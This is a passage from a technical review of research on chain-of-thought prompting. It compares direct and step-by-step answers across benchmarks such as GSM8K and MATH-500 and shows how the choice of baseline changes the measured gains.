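The jump from 46% to 85% is striking, but step 2 uses the correct answer to the question the model is about to answer. If the answer is "yes", the procedure keeps the states that make the model output "yes". The resulting direction might encode the answer itself rather than a way of finding it. One way to check is to target a wrong answer and see whether the procedure produces it just as often.

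This probably doesn't fully explain the arithmetic results, because the steered models wrote out short calculations. On GSM8K, steered Llama used 39 tokens on average, compared with 179 for chain of thought. Some of the improvement therefore came from brief written reasoning, so the 85% figure doesn't measure what the model can do in a single step.

Either way, the method isn't a usable prompt. Averaging the directions over a task gave no improvement, even on the questions used to build the average. Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a model to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, but accuracy stayed at the level of an ordinary direct answer.

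Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, studied logic questions whose answer is "true", "false" or "unknown". They compared the probabilities a model gave each answer with the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the right answer from the model's hidden states. On questions with unfamiliar vocabulary, the probe for Qwen3.5-9B was right 83.0% of the time. The model's highest-scoring answer was right 33.3% of the time, because it was "unknown" for 999 of 1,000 questions.

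The probe needs known answers for training, and it may pick up information that the model never uses. Yan and colleagues therefore also tried a much simpler correction, which adds a fixed amount to each answer's score. In one example where the correct answer was "true":

| Answer | Original score | Amount added | Corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | −5.89 | 3.25 | −2.64 |
| False | −6.18 | 1.55 | −4.63 |
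| Unknown | −3.49 | 0 | −3.49 |

The correction uses the same amounts for every question, so it can't contain the answer to any particular one. It raised accuracy from 33.3% to 60.2% on the unfamiliar vocabulary and from 33.4% to 67.8% on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems in ordinary English. On ProofWriter, it fixed 474 wrong answers and made 130 correct ones wrong. These gains are good evidence that the model's scores contained useful information about individual questions, which a strong preference for "unknown" had hidden.

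Yan and colleagues could choose the amounts using as few as 25 questions, without knowing the correct answers. They assumed that the three answers were equally common, which was true of their test sets but may not be true elsewhere. The correction also requires access to the model's scores, so a user can't apply it by rewording a prompt. It didn't reliably improve two models from the older Pythia family.

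### Repeating the question and adding filler

A model's hidden states can't draw on later words, so when a list comes before the question, the model processes the list without access to the question. Any user can repeat the whole prompt so that the second copy of the list comes after the first copy of the question, which lets the model use the question when it processes the list again.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested repeating the prompt on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They asked the models not to reason. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly reduced it in none. The comparisons included the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. Their threshold for significance was lenient, but chance alone would produce only a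 few such improvements and about as many declines.

Repetition helped most on a task designed to show its effect, which asked for the 25th name in a list of 50. It raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task from 21.33% to 97.33%. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition made little difference, with 5 improvements, 1 decline and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues suggest this is because written reasoning often begins by restating the question.

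Evidence on filler is more mixed. Leviathan and colleagues padded prompts with full stops to the length of the repeated version and saw no improvement. But in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), adding spaces, dashes or other filler raised the accuracy of small open models by up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions. Smaller models generally gained more. The kind of filler mattered too, since more than 64 copies of a special padding token badly hurt most of the models.

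Filler can also help a stronger model with mathematics. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems when it had to begin its reply with the answer. Putting the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem raised this to 51%, as did repeating the problem several times. With built-in reasoning, the model solved about 91%.

These gains are consistent with the limit on depth. Filler lets a model compute more hidden states in parallel, which may help with a problem that splits into parts. But it doesn't record intermediate results, so it can't replace the written positions in a long enough game with five cups.

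## Controlled comparisons of direct and step-by-step instructions

In a controlled comparison, one model answers the same questions under different prompts, so any difference in accuracy comes from the prompts or from chance. In the first of these comparisons, published in 2022, some models' accuracy on mathematics more than tripled when they wrote out their reasoning. Later work covered more subjects and found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic.

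### The first experiments

Wei and colleagues compared few-shot prompts with and without the working, as in the apple example. On GSM8K, showing the working raised accuracy from 17.9% to 56.9% for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and from 15.6% to 46.9% for the largest GPT-3 model.

Small models did worse with chain of thought. The accuracy of a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0% to 2.4%, and that of a LaMDA model with 8 billion fell from 3.2% to 1.6%. The small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and often didn't reach an answer that a program could read. Wei and colleagues concluded that chain of thought helps only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. In 2024, however, Sprague and colleagues tested a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, and its accuracy rose from 18.5% with a direct answer to 85.4% with chain of thought.

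The gain also depended on how many steps a problem needed. On one-step problems, PaLM got 94.1% right with either prompt. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems, its accuracy rose from 42.2% with the direct prompt to 94.7% with the step-by-step prompt.

Chain of thought makes a model write more tokens, so Wei and colleagues tested whether extra tokens would help on their own. They changed what LaMDA's largest version, with 137 billion parameters, wrote before its answer:

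| Written before the answer | GSM8K accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 6.5% |
| One dot for each character in the equation needed | 6.4% |
| Only an equation | 5.4% |
| Chain of thought | 14.3% |

Neither the dots nor the equation helped on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues think its problems are too hard for the model to turn into an equation without first working through the wording. On MAWPS, an easier collection of word problems, writing an equation raised accuracy from 43.2% to 50.1%, while a chain of thought raised it to 57.9%.

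The results held when different people wrote the explanations. Three of the researchers separately wrote out the working for the same examples, and LaMDA scored between 14.3% and 17.6% on GSM8K with each version. The wording mattered more on a task about whether a coin is still heads up after several people flip it or leave it alone, where accuracy ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on who wrote the working.

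A few months later, Kojima and colleagues tested "Let's think step by step" on 12 datasets, without any examples. They also reran the few-shot prompts on the same large GPT-3 model, so the effect of the examples can be separated from the effect of the reasoning:

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer, no examples | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Direct answer, eight examples | 33.8% | 15.6% |
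| Chain of thought, no examples | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Chain of thought, eight examples | 93.0% | 48.7% |

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by about 60 percentage points on MultiArith and by 30 or more on GSM8K, with or without examples. Adding eight examples raised it by at most 16 points. Most of the improvement that Wei and colleagues found therefore probably came from the reasoning rather than the examples.

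Some of the other gains were much less reliable. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pear would sink in water. When Kojima and colleagues requested the answer with a phrase adapted to the question format, chain of thought raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%, a gain of 42.1 points. When they used the plain phrase "The answer is", it lowered accuracy from 54.3% to 52.3%. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the 12.7% score probably means that many direct replies contained no usable "yes" or "no". On GSM8K, the phrase made little difference. Chain of thought gained 30.3 points with the adapted phrase and 28.0 with the plain one.

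### Which tasks benefit

By 2024, many researchers assumed that chain of thought would help with almost any kind of reasoning. Sprague and colleagues tested this first by collecting published results. Among 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, they found 110 that compared chain of thought with a direct answer on the same model and dataset. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. When a paper tried several versions of a prompt, Sprague and colleagues used the best result for each strategy.

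Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without it. Several of the other tasks where it did help also involved mathematics or logic. For example, one "spatial reasoning" task involves determining whether a series of moves leads back to the start, which mostly requires counting steps.

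An average over published papers depends on what researchers chose to test and report, so Sprague and colleagues ran their own comparison with 14 models on 20 datasets. They found a similar pattern. The models ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Kind of task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
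| Symbolic reasoning and logic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Reasoning in ordinary language | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

The figure for mathematics is probably too low, because that category includes GPQA, the larger set from which GPQA Diamond is drawn. All 14 models scored between 18% and 28% on GPQA with either prompt, and guessing gets about 25%. GPT-4o did no better than Llama 2 7B, although it was far ahead on nearly every other dataset, so the test may have been run or scored incorrectly. Without GPQA, the average gain on mathematics is about 37 points.

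The averages in the last three rows are small, but they also include some real gains. Sprague and colleagues tested 182 combinations of model and dataset in these categories, and 59 improved significantly by a strict statistical threshold. Nearly half of those were on MMLU and its harder version, MMLU Pro. Others were on MuSR, a set of long puzzles that includes murder mysteries. GPT-4o solved 70.8% of the mysteries when answering directly and 87.6% with chain of thought.

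Step-by-step instructions sometimes lowered accuracy. On another MuSR task, assigning people to jobs, they reduced Qwen 2 72B's accuracy from 66.8% to 58.0%. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) looked for similar losses in tasks where deliberation makes people do worse.

#### The equals sign

MMLU mixes many subjects, so Sprague and colleagues looked for a simple way to identify the questions on which reasoning helped. The best predictor they found was an equals sign in the question or the model's reply. Questions that met this condition accounted for as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU.

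That figure is near the top of the range. The share was about 10% for Llama 2 7B and 100% for Qwen 2 7B, and the median across the 14 models was about 62%. GPT-4o is a more typical case. Its total gain was 4.2 points, with 2.4 from questions with an equals sign and 1.8 from the rest. But only 10.3% of the questions had an equals sign, so the gain within each group was very different:

- With an equals sign: 2.4 ÷ 0.103 ≈ 23 points
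- Without one: 1.8 ÷ 0.897 ≈ 2 points

This is strong evidence that GPT-4o benefited mainly on questions with calculations. It's less useful for deciding in advance when to ask for reasoning, because the equals sign may appear only in the reply, when the model has already done the reasoning.

#### Does the question format explain the pattern?

Twelve of the 20 datasets are multiple choice, which makes gains look smaller. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses among four options on the others. Its accuracy is:

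*k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4 = 0.25 + 0.75*k*

If reasoning raises *k* from 40% to 60%, accuracy rises by only 15 points. The three datasets with the largest gains all require a number or expression as the answer and offer no options, so the answer format might explain some of the contrast between mathematics and other subjects.

Answer format cannot fully explain the gains from step-by-step instructions. On MMLU's elementary mathematics questions, which are multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 46.8% with direct instructions to 88.4% with step-by-step instructions. On MuSiQue, which asks for short answers that combine several facts, Sprague and colleagues found no overall gain. They also found that telling models to plan their responses to open-ended questions before writing them helped only slightly. Few of the papers they collected tested long responses, so the evidence on essays,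 advice and other open-ended writing is limited.

### Planning a solution and carrying it out

Solving a mathematics problem involves working out what to calculate and then calculating it. Sprague and colleagues call these planning and execution. For the apple problem, a plan could be a short program:

start = 23, used = 20, bought = 6, answer = start − used + bought

To see whether written reasoning helps with planning or execution (doing the arithmetic), Sprague and colleagues first had models write a formal plan for each problem. The models then answered immediately, worked through the plan in writing, or passed it to software (a Python interpreter for mathematics and a theorem prover for logic).

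The table gives GPT-4o mini's accuracy. GSM8K-Hard is GSM8K with larger numbers, and the last two columns are sets of logic questions.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub | FOLIO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 32.8% | 12.3% | 44.3% | 64.0% |
| Plan, then direct answer | 39.3% | 17.4% | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Plan, then written steps | 92.0% | 51.5% | 63.2% | 70.4% |
| Chain of thought | 94.2% | 52.2% | 59.2% | 70.4% |
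| Plan, then software | 90.5% | 70.4% | 90.7% | 62.6% |

GPT-4o mini could usually write a correct plan for solving GSM8K problems, since software using these plans got the right answer 90.5% of the time. But the model's own accuracy was only 39.3% when it had to answer immediately after writing a plan, compared with 92.0% when it worked through the plan in writing. Its main difficulty was therefore carrying out the plan, which fits the idea that written steps help by storing intermediate results.

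The logic results are less clear. On ContextHub, most of the gain came from writing the plan, and working through it added only 7 points.

Software was much better than written steps on GSM8K-Hard and ContextHub, but it only works if the model writes a plan that runs. On FOLIO, about a quarter of GPT-4o mini's plans failed to run, and Sprague and colleagues replaced the missing answers with random guesses. The software's advantage also depends on how hard the calculations are. When Wei and colleagues used a calculator to correct the arithmetic in PaLM's reasoning on GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 56.9% to 58.6%.

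### Right on average and right every time

Most of these experiments test each question only once per prompt, so they can't measure how often a model would answer it correctly when its replies vary between runs. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked each question 25 times under each condition in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*.

They used the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and tested eight models, five of them ordinary models and three with built-in reasoning. There were three conditions:

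- **Direct:** "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer."
- **Step by step:** "Think step by step."
- **Default:** no instruction about how to answer, and no required answer format.

Compared with the direct condition, "Think step by step" raised the average accuracy of all five ordinary models. The gains ranged from 4.4 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, which was not statistically significant, to 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13.5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For the models with built-in reasoning, the instruction made little difference:

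| Model with built-in reasoning | Change in average accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- |
| o4-mini | +3.1 |
| o3-mini | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.3 |

Meincke and colleagues also measured the share of questions that each model answered correctly all 25 times. This share rose by 10.1 points (20 questions) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did not change significantly for GPT-4o. It fell significantly for the other three ordinary models, even though their average accuracy had gone up. The largest fall was 17.2 points (34 questions), for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

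#### How the two measures can move in opposite directions

If a model has probability *p* of answering a question correctly on each run, and the runs are independent, its chance of being right all 25 times is *p*²⁵. This is very sensitive to rare mistakes:

| Chance of being right on one run | Chance of being right on all 25 |
| --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 98% |
| 99% | 78% |
| 98% | 60% |
| 95% | 28% |
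| 90% | 7% |

A model that answers a question correctly 98% of the time is very reliable by most standards, but it fails this test about 40% of the time.

Now imagine a test with 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones. With a direct answer, the model always gets the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. With chain of thought, it makes an occasional mistake on the easy questions but sometimes solves the hard ones:

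| | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of being right on each easy question | 100% | 98% |
| Chance of being right on each hard question | 0% | 35% |
| Average accuracy | 60% | 72.8% |
| Questions right all 25 times | 60 | About 36 |

Average accuracy rises by almost 13 points, but the number of questions the model always gets right falls by about 24. Meincke and colleagues describe the same trade-off in their results, where reasoning helps on difficult questions but occasionally causes errors on easy ones.

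The length of the replies probably contributes. To answer a multiple-choice question directly, a model may need to sample only one important token, the letter of the answer. If it gives the right letter a probability of 99.9%, it will almost always answer correctly. With chain of thought, it samples hundreds of tokens first, and an unlucky choice early on can cause errors in the rest of the reasoning.

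Which measure matters depends on how people use the model. Someone who asks a question once should care most about average accuracy. Getting the same question right every time matters more when many people will ask it, or when a program will run the same check thousands of times. Consistency alone isn't enough, because a model can give the same wrong answer 25 times.

Meincke and colleagues also used less strict thresholds. On one, a model passes a question if it answers correctly in at least 51% of runs, or 13 out of 25. The step-by-step instruction raised o4-mini's score on this measure by 5.6 points. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 13.1 points when all 25 answers had to be correct and by 7.1 points at a 90% threshold.

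#### What the extra accuracy costs

For ordinary models, step-by-step requests took 35% to 600% longer than direct ones, an extra 5 to 15 seconds. For models with built-in reasoning, they took 20% to 80% longer, an extra 10 to 20 seconds, and scores rose or fell by about 3 points.

Sprague and colleagues point out that the basic comparison is unequal because step-by-step replies use more computation. In their tests, GPT-4o's answer on GSM8K began about 28 characters into a direct reply and about 1,035 characters into a chain-of-thought reply. A fairer test would give both strategies the same amount of computation, for example by asking for a direct answer several times with different prompts and combining the results. They didn't run that test, so the small gains they found outside mathematics might disappear under equal computation, though the gains of 30 points or more on mathematics probably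 wouldn't.

#### The default condition

People don't normally tell a model to answer without thinking. Meincke and colleagues found that most models wrote some brief reasoning by default, and that asking these models to think step by step had little effect. Comparing step-by-step answers with direct answers can therefore greatly overstate how much a user would gain by adding "Think step by step" to an ordinary prompt. In some cases, telling the model not to explain may lower accuracy more than "Think step by step" raises it.

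The default condition also differs from the others in answer format, so comparing it with them doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the instructions. The direct condition is imperfect too, because Ariel and colleagues found that many models reason in writing even when told not to.

### A partial retest in 2026

The models in these studies, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini, are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so gains measured in 2024 or 2025 may not predict today's gains well. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) revisited the original prompts on GSM8K, but its models were also old, being small models from 2024. Of these, Mathstral specializes in mathematics, while Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 are general-purpose.

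| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The problem alone | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Worked examples by people, best result | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Worked examples by the model itself, best result | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

The third row is close to the method that Wei and colleagues introduced. For Mathstral and Qwen2.5, it was now worse than giving no examples or instructions, even with the number of examples and way of finding the answer that worked best among those tested. "Let's think step by step" still helped all three models, but added only 2.3 points for Mathstral and Qwen2.5, compared with 14.1 for Llama.

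One of Llama's replies suggests why step-by-step instructions helped it more than Mathstral. Given a problem about mixing two fruit drinks without such an instruction, Llama began with a wrong answer, 16 liters. It then worked out the correct total of 15, but kept going and returned to 16. Mathstral reasoned first without being asked and got the problem right. An instruction to think step by step can help a model that sometimes answers too soon, but it is less useful to one that already reasons first.

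Pushkin and colleagues think human-written examples distract models by making them copy an unfamiliar style and format. The last row of the table supports this, since the models did better with examples in their own style. Alternatively, the human solutions may be too brief. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that rewriting their examples in the concise style of GSM8K's solutions lowered LaMDA's accuracy from 14.3% to 11.1%.

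Format also caused large scoring errors. GSM8K's solutions put a special marker before the final number, and one scoring method looked for that marker. With a single worked example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% this way. When Pushkin and colleagues instead prompted the model to state its final answer separately, it scored 86.9%.

Their experiment had no direct-answer condition, so it can't show how much these models gain from reasoning. But it shows that worked examples are no longer a reliable baseline, because a new prompting method could appear to improve Mathstral's accuracy by almost 10 points over worked examples when removing the examples would have produced the same gain.

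## Measurement studies: when a requested direct answer contains reasoning

To measure the gain from chain of thought, researchers need direct answers that contain no reasoning, but they usually haven't ensured this. Of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined, only four restricted what the model could write when answering directly. In the other 16, the researchers asked for the final answer, showed examples with answers alone, or just posed the question, none of which prevented the model from writing out reasoning.

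If the model reasons even when asked for a direct answer, the control condition contains part of the effect that the experiment is supposed to measure. A drug trial has the same problem when some people in the placebo group take the drug, which makes the drug look less effective than it is.

### Requested and forced answers

A requested direct answer is one the model gives after an instruction such as "Give only the final answer, without any working." To get a forced direct answer, the researcher writes the start of the model's reply, up to the point where the answer belongs, and cuts the model off a few tokens later. Ariel and colleagues ended this prewritten text with the opening of an answer box and allowed at most 16 more tokens. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used a stricter limit, allowing DeepSeek-R1 only one token.

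In one MATH-500 problem, a boy wants to divide 10 by 2/3, and the question is what number he should multiply 10 by. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters replied:

| Condition | What the model wrote | Length | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requested | The rule for dividing by a fraction, then the answer | 84 tokens | 3/2 |
| Forced | The answer alone | 12 tokens | 10 × 3/2 (wrong) |
| Chain of thought | A restatement of the problem, the working, then the answer | 218 tokens | 3/2 |

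The requested reply is a short chain of thought, although the instruction told the model not to write one.

The main experiment used 29 open-weight models (models anyone can download) from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, each with up to 35 billion parameters. Ariel and colleagues repeated it on six larger models, the biggest with 675 billion parameters, and on Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba. They switched off built-in reasoning in every model that had it.

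Each model answered questions from GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard in all three conditions. Small changes to a prompt can affect accuracy, so the researchers averaged each model's gain across 24 randomly drawn prompt templates that differed in wording and layout. They then tested their findings on a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, which they had held back until they finished analyzing the others. Its questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages.

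### How often models reasoned anyway

A requested answer counts as long if it exceeds 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers, and *w* is the share of a model's requested answers that are long. Across the 29 models, the average *w* was 43% on both mathematics benchmarks and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. Individual models ranged from 0% to 100% on GSM8K.

A long reply might only restate the question, so Ariel and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read 2,525 requested answers and look for a step that the question didn't already state, such as a calculation. Claude found such a step in at most 1% of the short answers, and in 68% of the long answers on MATH-500, 63% on GSM8K and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. It agreed with two human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. So on these benchmarks, *w* overstates how often models reason, but it misses very few replies that contain reasoning.

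Some much larger models behave the same way. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with built-in reasoning off or at its lowest setting. A judge model checked the text before each answer for reasoning. The table gives the share of replies that contained reasoning.

| Answer format | No instruction about reasoning | Told to answer without any reasoning |
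| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7% | 62.0% |

The instruction worked well when the model had options to choose from and poorly when it had to produce a number or expression. The mathematics questions were harder, but the answer format also mattered. Lei and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the same numerical questions in different formats, without telling it to avoid reasoning. It reasoned in 37% of replies when checking a proposed answer, 87% when choosing from a list and 90% when given no options.

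The 62% figure also averages over models that behaved very differently. On GSM8K, GPT-5.4 gave a bare answer every time, and the instruction lowered its accuracy by 22.7 percentage points. Qwen3-235B gave a bare answer in only 0.5% of replies, and its accuracy rose by 0.9 points. Someone who measured gains against these answers could conclude that GPT-5.4 depends far more on written reasoning than Qwen3-235B does, but the two models also clearly differed in how often they followed the instruction.

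Switching off a model's built-in reasoning isn't enough to keep reasoning out of its replies either. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models with built-in reasoning off, and a judge found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the replies. The study didn't ask for bare answers, and its printed sample prompt tells the model to reason step by step, so the result doesn't show that models disobey a request for a direct answer.

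### How reasoning affected requested answers

Models reasoned more often on harder questions, so comparing all long answers with all short ones would be misleading. Ariel and colleagues instead compared the three conditions on the same questions. On MATH-500:

| Questions where the requested answer was | Forced | Requested | Chain of thought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long | 17.7% | 38.0% | 46.9% |
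| Short | 27.9% | 24.3% | not reported |

Long requested answers were more than twice as accurate as forced answers to the same questions, while short ones were slightly less accurate.

Stronger evidence comes from testing four versions of the sentence that asks for the final answer while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Across these versions, the share of long replies (*w*) varied by at least 20 points in 13 models on GSM8K and 15 on MATH-500. In every one of these models, requested accuracy rose with *w*, while forced accuracy stayed flat.

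This makes requested answers an unreliable baseline. On GSM8K, average requested accuracy was 6.8 points above forced accuracy with one wording of the request and 17.8 points above it with another. Rewording one sentence could therefore change the average measured gain by roughly 10 points.

Every GSM8K reply was long when the prompt gave no instruction about showing working, and a third were still long when it ended with "Do not show any working under any circumstances". Stricter wording helps, but apparently no wording can guarantee a direct answer from every model.

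### Correcting the gain

Let *C*, *R* and *F* be a model's accuracy with chain of thought, with requested answers and with forced answers. The requested gain is *C* − *R* and the forced gain is *C* − *F*. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain of thought, and that short ones are as accurate as forced answers. If the questions in both groups are otherwise similar, then:

*R* ≈ *wC* + (1 − *w*)*F*

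Subtracting both sides from *C* gives:

*C* − *R* ≈ (1 − *w*)(*C* − *F*)

The right-hand side is the corrected gain, which estimates the requested gain from only the forced gain and a count of long replies. If a model reasons in every requested direct answer, *w* is 1 and the corrected gain is zero, because the model already reasons without being asked for chain of thought.

Qwen4-Max answered 398 MATH-500 questions under eight templates, and 79% of its requested answers were long. Its forced gain was 16.0 points, so its corrected gain is:

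(1 − 0.79) × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points

Ariel and colleagues measured a requested gain of 2.7 points, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 3.9. Reasoning in the requested direct answers therefore explains most of the difference between 2.7 and 16.0. The model uses written reasoning on most of these problems whether or not it is asked to, so the 2.7 points understate how much it needs that reasoning to solve them.

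Qwen4-Max also answered 100 questions from each benchmark under all the templates:

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain-of-thought accuracy | 96.3% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| Requested accuracy | 94.9% | 95.5% | 84.0% |
| Forced accuracy | 90.2% | 83.9% | 75.9% |
| Long requested answers (*w*) | 76% | 76% | 39% |
| Requested gain (points) | 1.4 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| Forced gain (points) | 6.1 | 15.0 | 16.2 |
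| Corrected gain (points) | 1.5 | 3.6 | 9.9 |

The correction works unusually well for this model because all 80 of its long answers that the judge read contained reasoning. The correction's assumptions hold only roughly across the smaller models. In the MATH-500 comparison above, long answers to requests for a direct answer were still 9 points less accurate than chain-of-thought answers.

The correction fails on HotpotQA because the answers are often long names, so a reply can exceed 16 tokens without any reasoning. Only 20% of long replies contained a reasoning step. Raising the cutoff to 64 tokens didn't fix this, because the higher cutoff missed 87% of the replies that did contain reasoning. Chain of thought also barely helps on this dataset, with a median gain of 0.7 points, so the correction had little to adjust.

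### Which model gains more

Reasoning in requested answers shrinks some models' measured gains from chain of thought more than others', because *w*, how often a model reasons in those answers, varies widely. This changes the order of the gains. Ariel and colleagues compared the gains of every pair of models, first against requested answers and then against forced ones. The model with the larger gain changed in 18% of pairs on BIG-Bench Hard, 20% on GSM8K and 21% on MATH-500.

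Two of the larger models show how this happens. On GSM8K:

| | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Large 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long requested answers (*w*) | 41% | 0% |
| Chain-of-thought accuracy | 95.1% | 96.8% |
| Requested accuracy | 56.4% | 56.5% |
| Forced accuracy | 34.5% | 56.2% |
| Requested gain (points) | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| Forced gain (points) | 60.6 | 40.6 |

The two models have almost the same accuracy when asked for a direct answer. When they are forced to give one, Llama loses more than a third of its accuracy and Mistral loses almost none. Llama gains 20 points more than Mistral by one measure and slightly less than Mistral by the other.

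Many of the reversals involve large differences between models. In 314 of the MATH-500 pairs, the two models' gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines, yet the order reversed in 50 of them. Random variation between prompts can't explain the reversals, since two random templates with the same baseline put 92% to 96% of pairs in the same order. Using corrected gains to predict the order of the requested gains produced errors in 24 of 406 pairs on MATH-500, compared with 84 for uncorrected forced gains. On GSM8K, correction reduced the errors from 83 to 48.

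### Claims about model size and solved examples

Kojima and colleagues reported in 2022 that chain of thought helps larger models more. Ariel and colleagues checked this in eight series of models. The models within each series came from the same developer and differed only in size. The table gives the number of series in which the gain from chain of thought rose with model size.

| Benchmark | Requested answers | Forced answers |
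| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| MATH-500 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Changing the baseline made the claim look weaker on mathematics but stronger on logic and language. Wei and colleagues' finding that chain of thought hurts the smallest models rarely held with either baseline.

The pattern was clearer when the researchers compared models by accuracy instead of size. On MATH-500, a model with 10 points higher forced accuracy had a forced gain about 11 points larger, while a model with 10 points higher requested accuracy had a requested gain only 0.3 points larger. Strong models seem to benefit from chain of thought about as much as weak ones when the gain is measured with requested answers, partly because strong models already reason when asked for a direct answer. Meincke and colleagues' claim that chain of thought mostly helps models that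 don't reason unprompted also rests on requested answers, so it may be partly a result of the measurement.

The size of this effect is uncertain. When Ariel and colleagues ranked the models on an outside index of capability, gains still rose less steeply with capability when answers were requested, but the difference was clear only on BIG-Bench Hard. Some published conclusions held up well, including Sprague and colleagues' finding that chain of thought helps symbolic tasks more than language tasks. The gap was 14.5 points with requested answers and 18.2 with forced ones.

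The baseline even changed whether solved examples seemed to help. On GSM8K, adding five questions with only their answers lowered requested accuracy by 5.7 points on average but raised forced accuracy by 2.9. The examples probably made models slightly better at answering directly but also stopped them from reasoning, cutting *w* from 43.7% to 4.0%. Forced accuracy shows only the improvement because forced answers contain little or no reasoning to lose.

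This result also suggests that some of the 16 unrestricted comparisons are sounder than they look, because the count includes every comparison in which models could have reasoned, whether or not they did. Wei and colleagues' direct prompts contained solved examples that showed only the answers, which probably kept most replies short. Sprague and colleagues checked that direct answers came early in the reply.

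### When starting a reply changes the answer

Forcing an answer by writing the start of the reply can also affect the answer in ways unrelated to reasoning. One Qwen model in the main experiment wrote long replies to only 4% of MATH-500 requests, so removing reasoning should have made little difference. But its accuracy rose from 36.2% with requested answers to 50.7% with forced ones. The main result doesn't depend on this model, since 18% of pairs still reversed on MATH-500 without it.

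Part of the explanation may be the format of the reply. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) scored eight open models by the option letter most likely to be the first token of the reply. This method can count a reply such as "A possible answer could be C" as a choice of A, because "A" is its first word. Starting the reply with a phrase that leads into the answer raised the models' average scores by 1.8 to 25.9 points. It raised Gemma 2 9B's score on MMLU from 33.9% to 72.1%, probably in large part because the letter now matched the answer the model was going to give.

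The opening can also lower scores by producing answers a program can't read. Lei and colleagues started replies with "The answer is" and an open box, let the models continue for up to 8,192 tokens, and scored only the first box. About a third of DeepSeek's first boxes were empty, unclosed or otherwise unusable. A Qwen model answered "yes" when asked whether a large crab could stretch out on a king-size mattress, then compared their sizes and corrected itself to "no". Another reply did the arithmetic inside the box, so an open box doesn't prevent reasoning unless the token limit is tight.

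Forcing answers this way cut average accuracy across four models from 83.8% to 32.8% on open-ended mathematics, and by less on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Lost reasoning probably explains most of the drop in mathematics, but unusable boxes account for some of it. The opening had little effect on two smaller Qwen models when Lei and colleagues put it in the user's message instead.

Frontier models may also detect the intervention. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they can distinguish text inserted into their side of a conversation from their own writing better than chance, and recommends that evaluations using such insertions check whether the model detects them. Whether detection affects short forced answers is unknown.

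### Choosing a baseline

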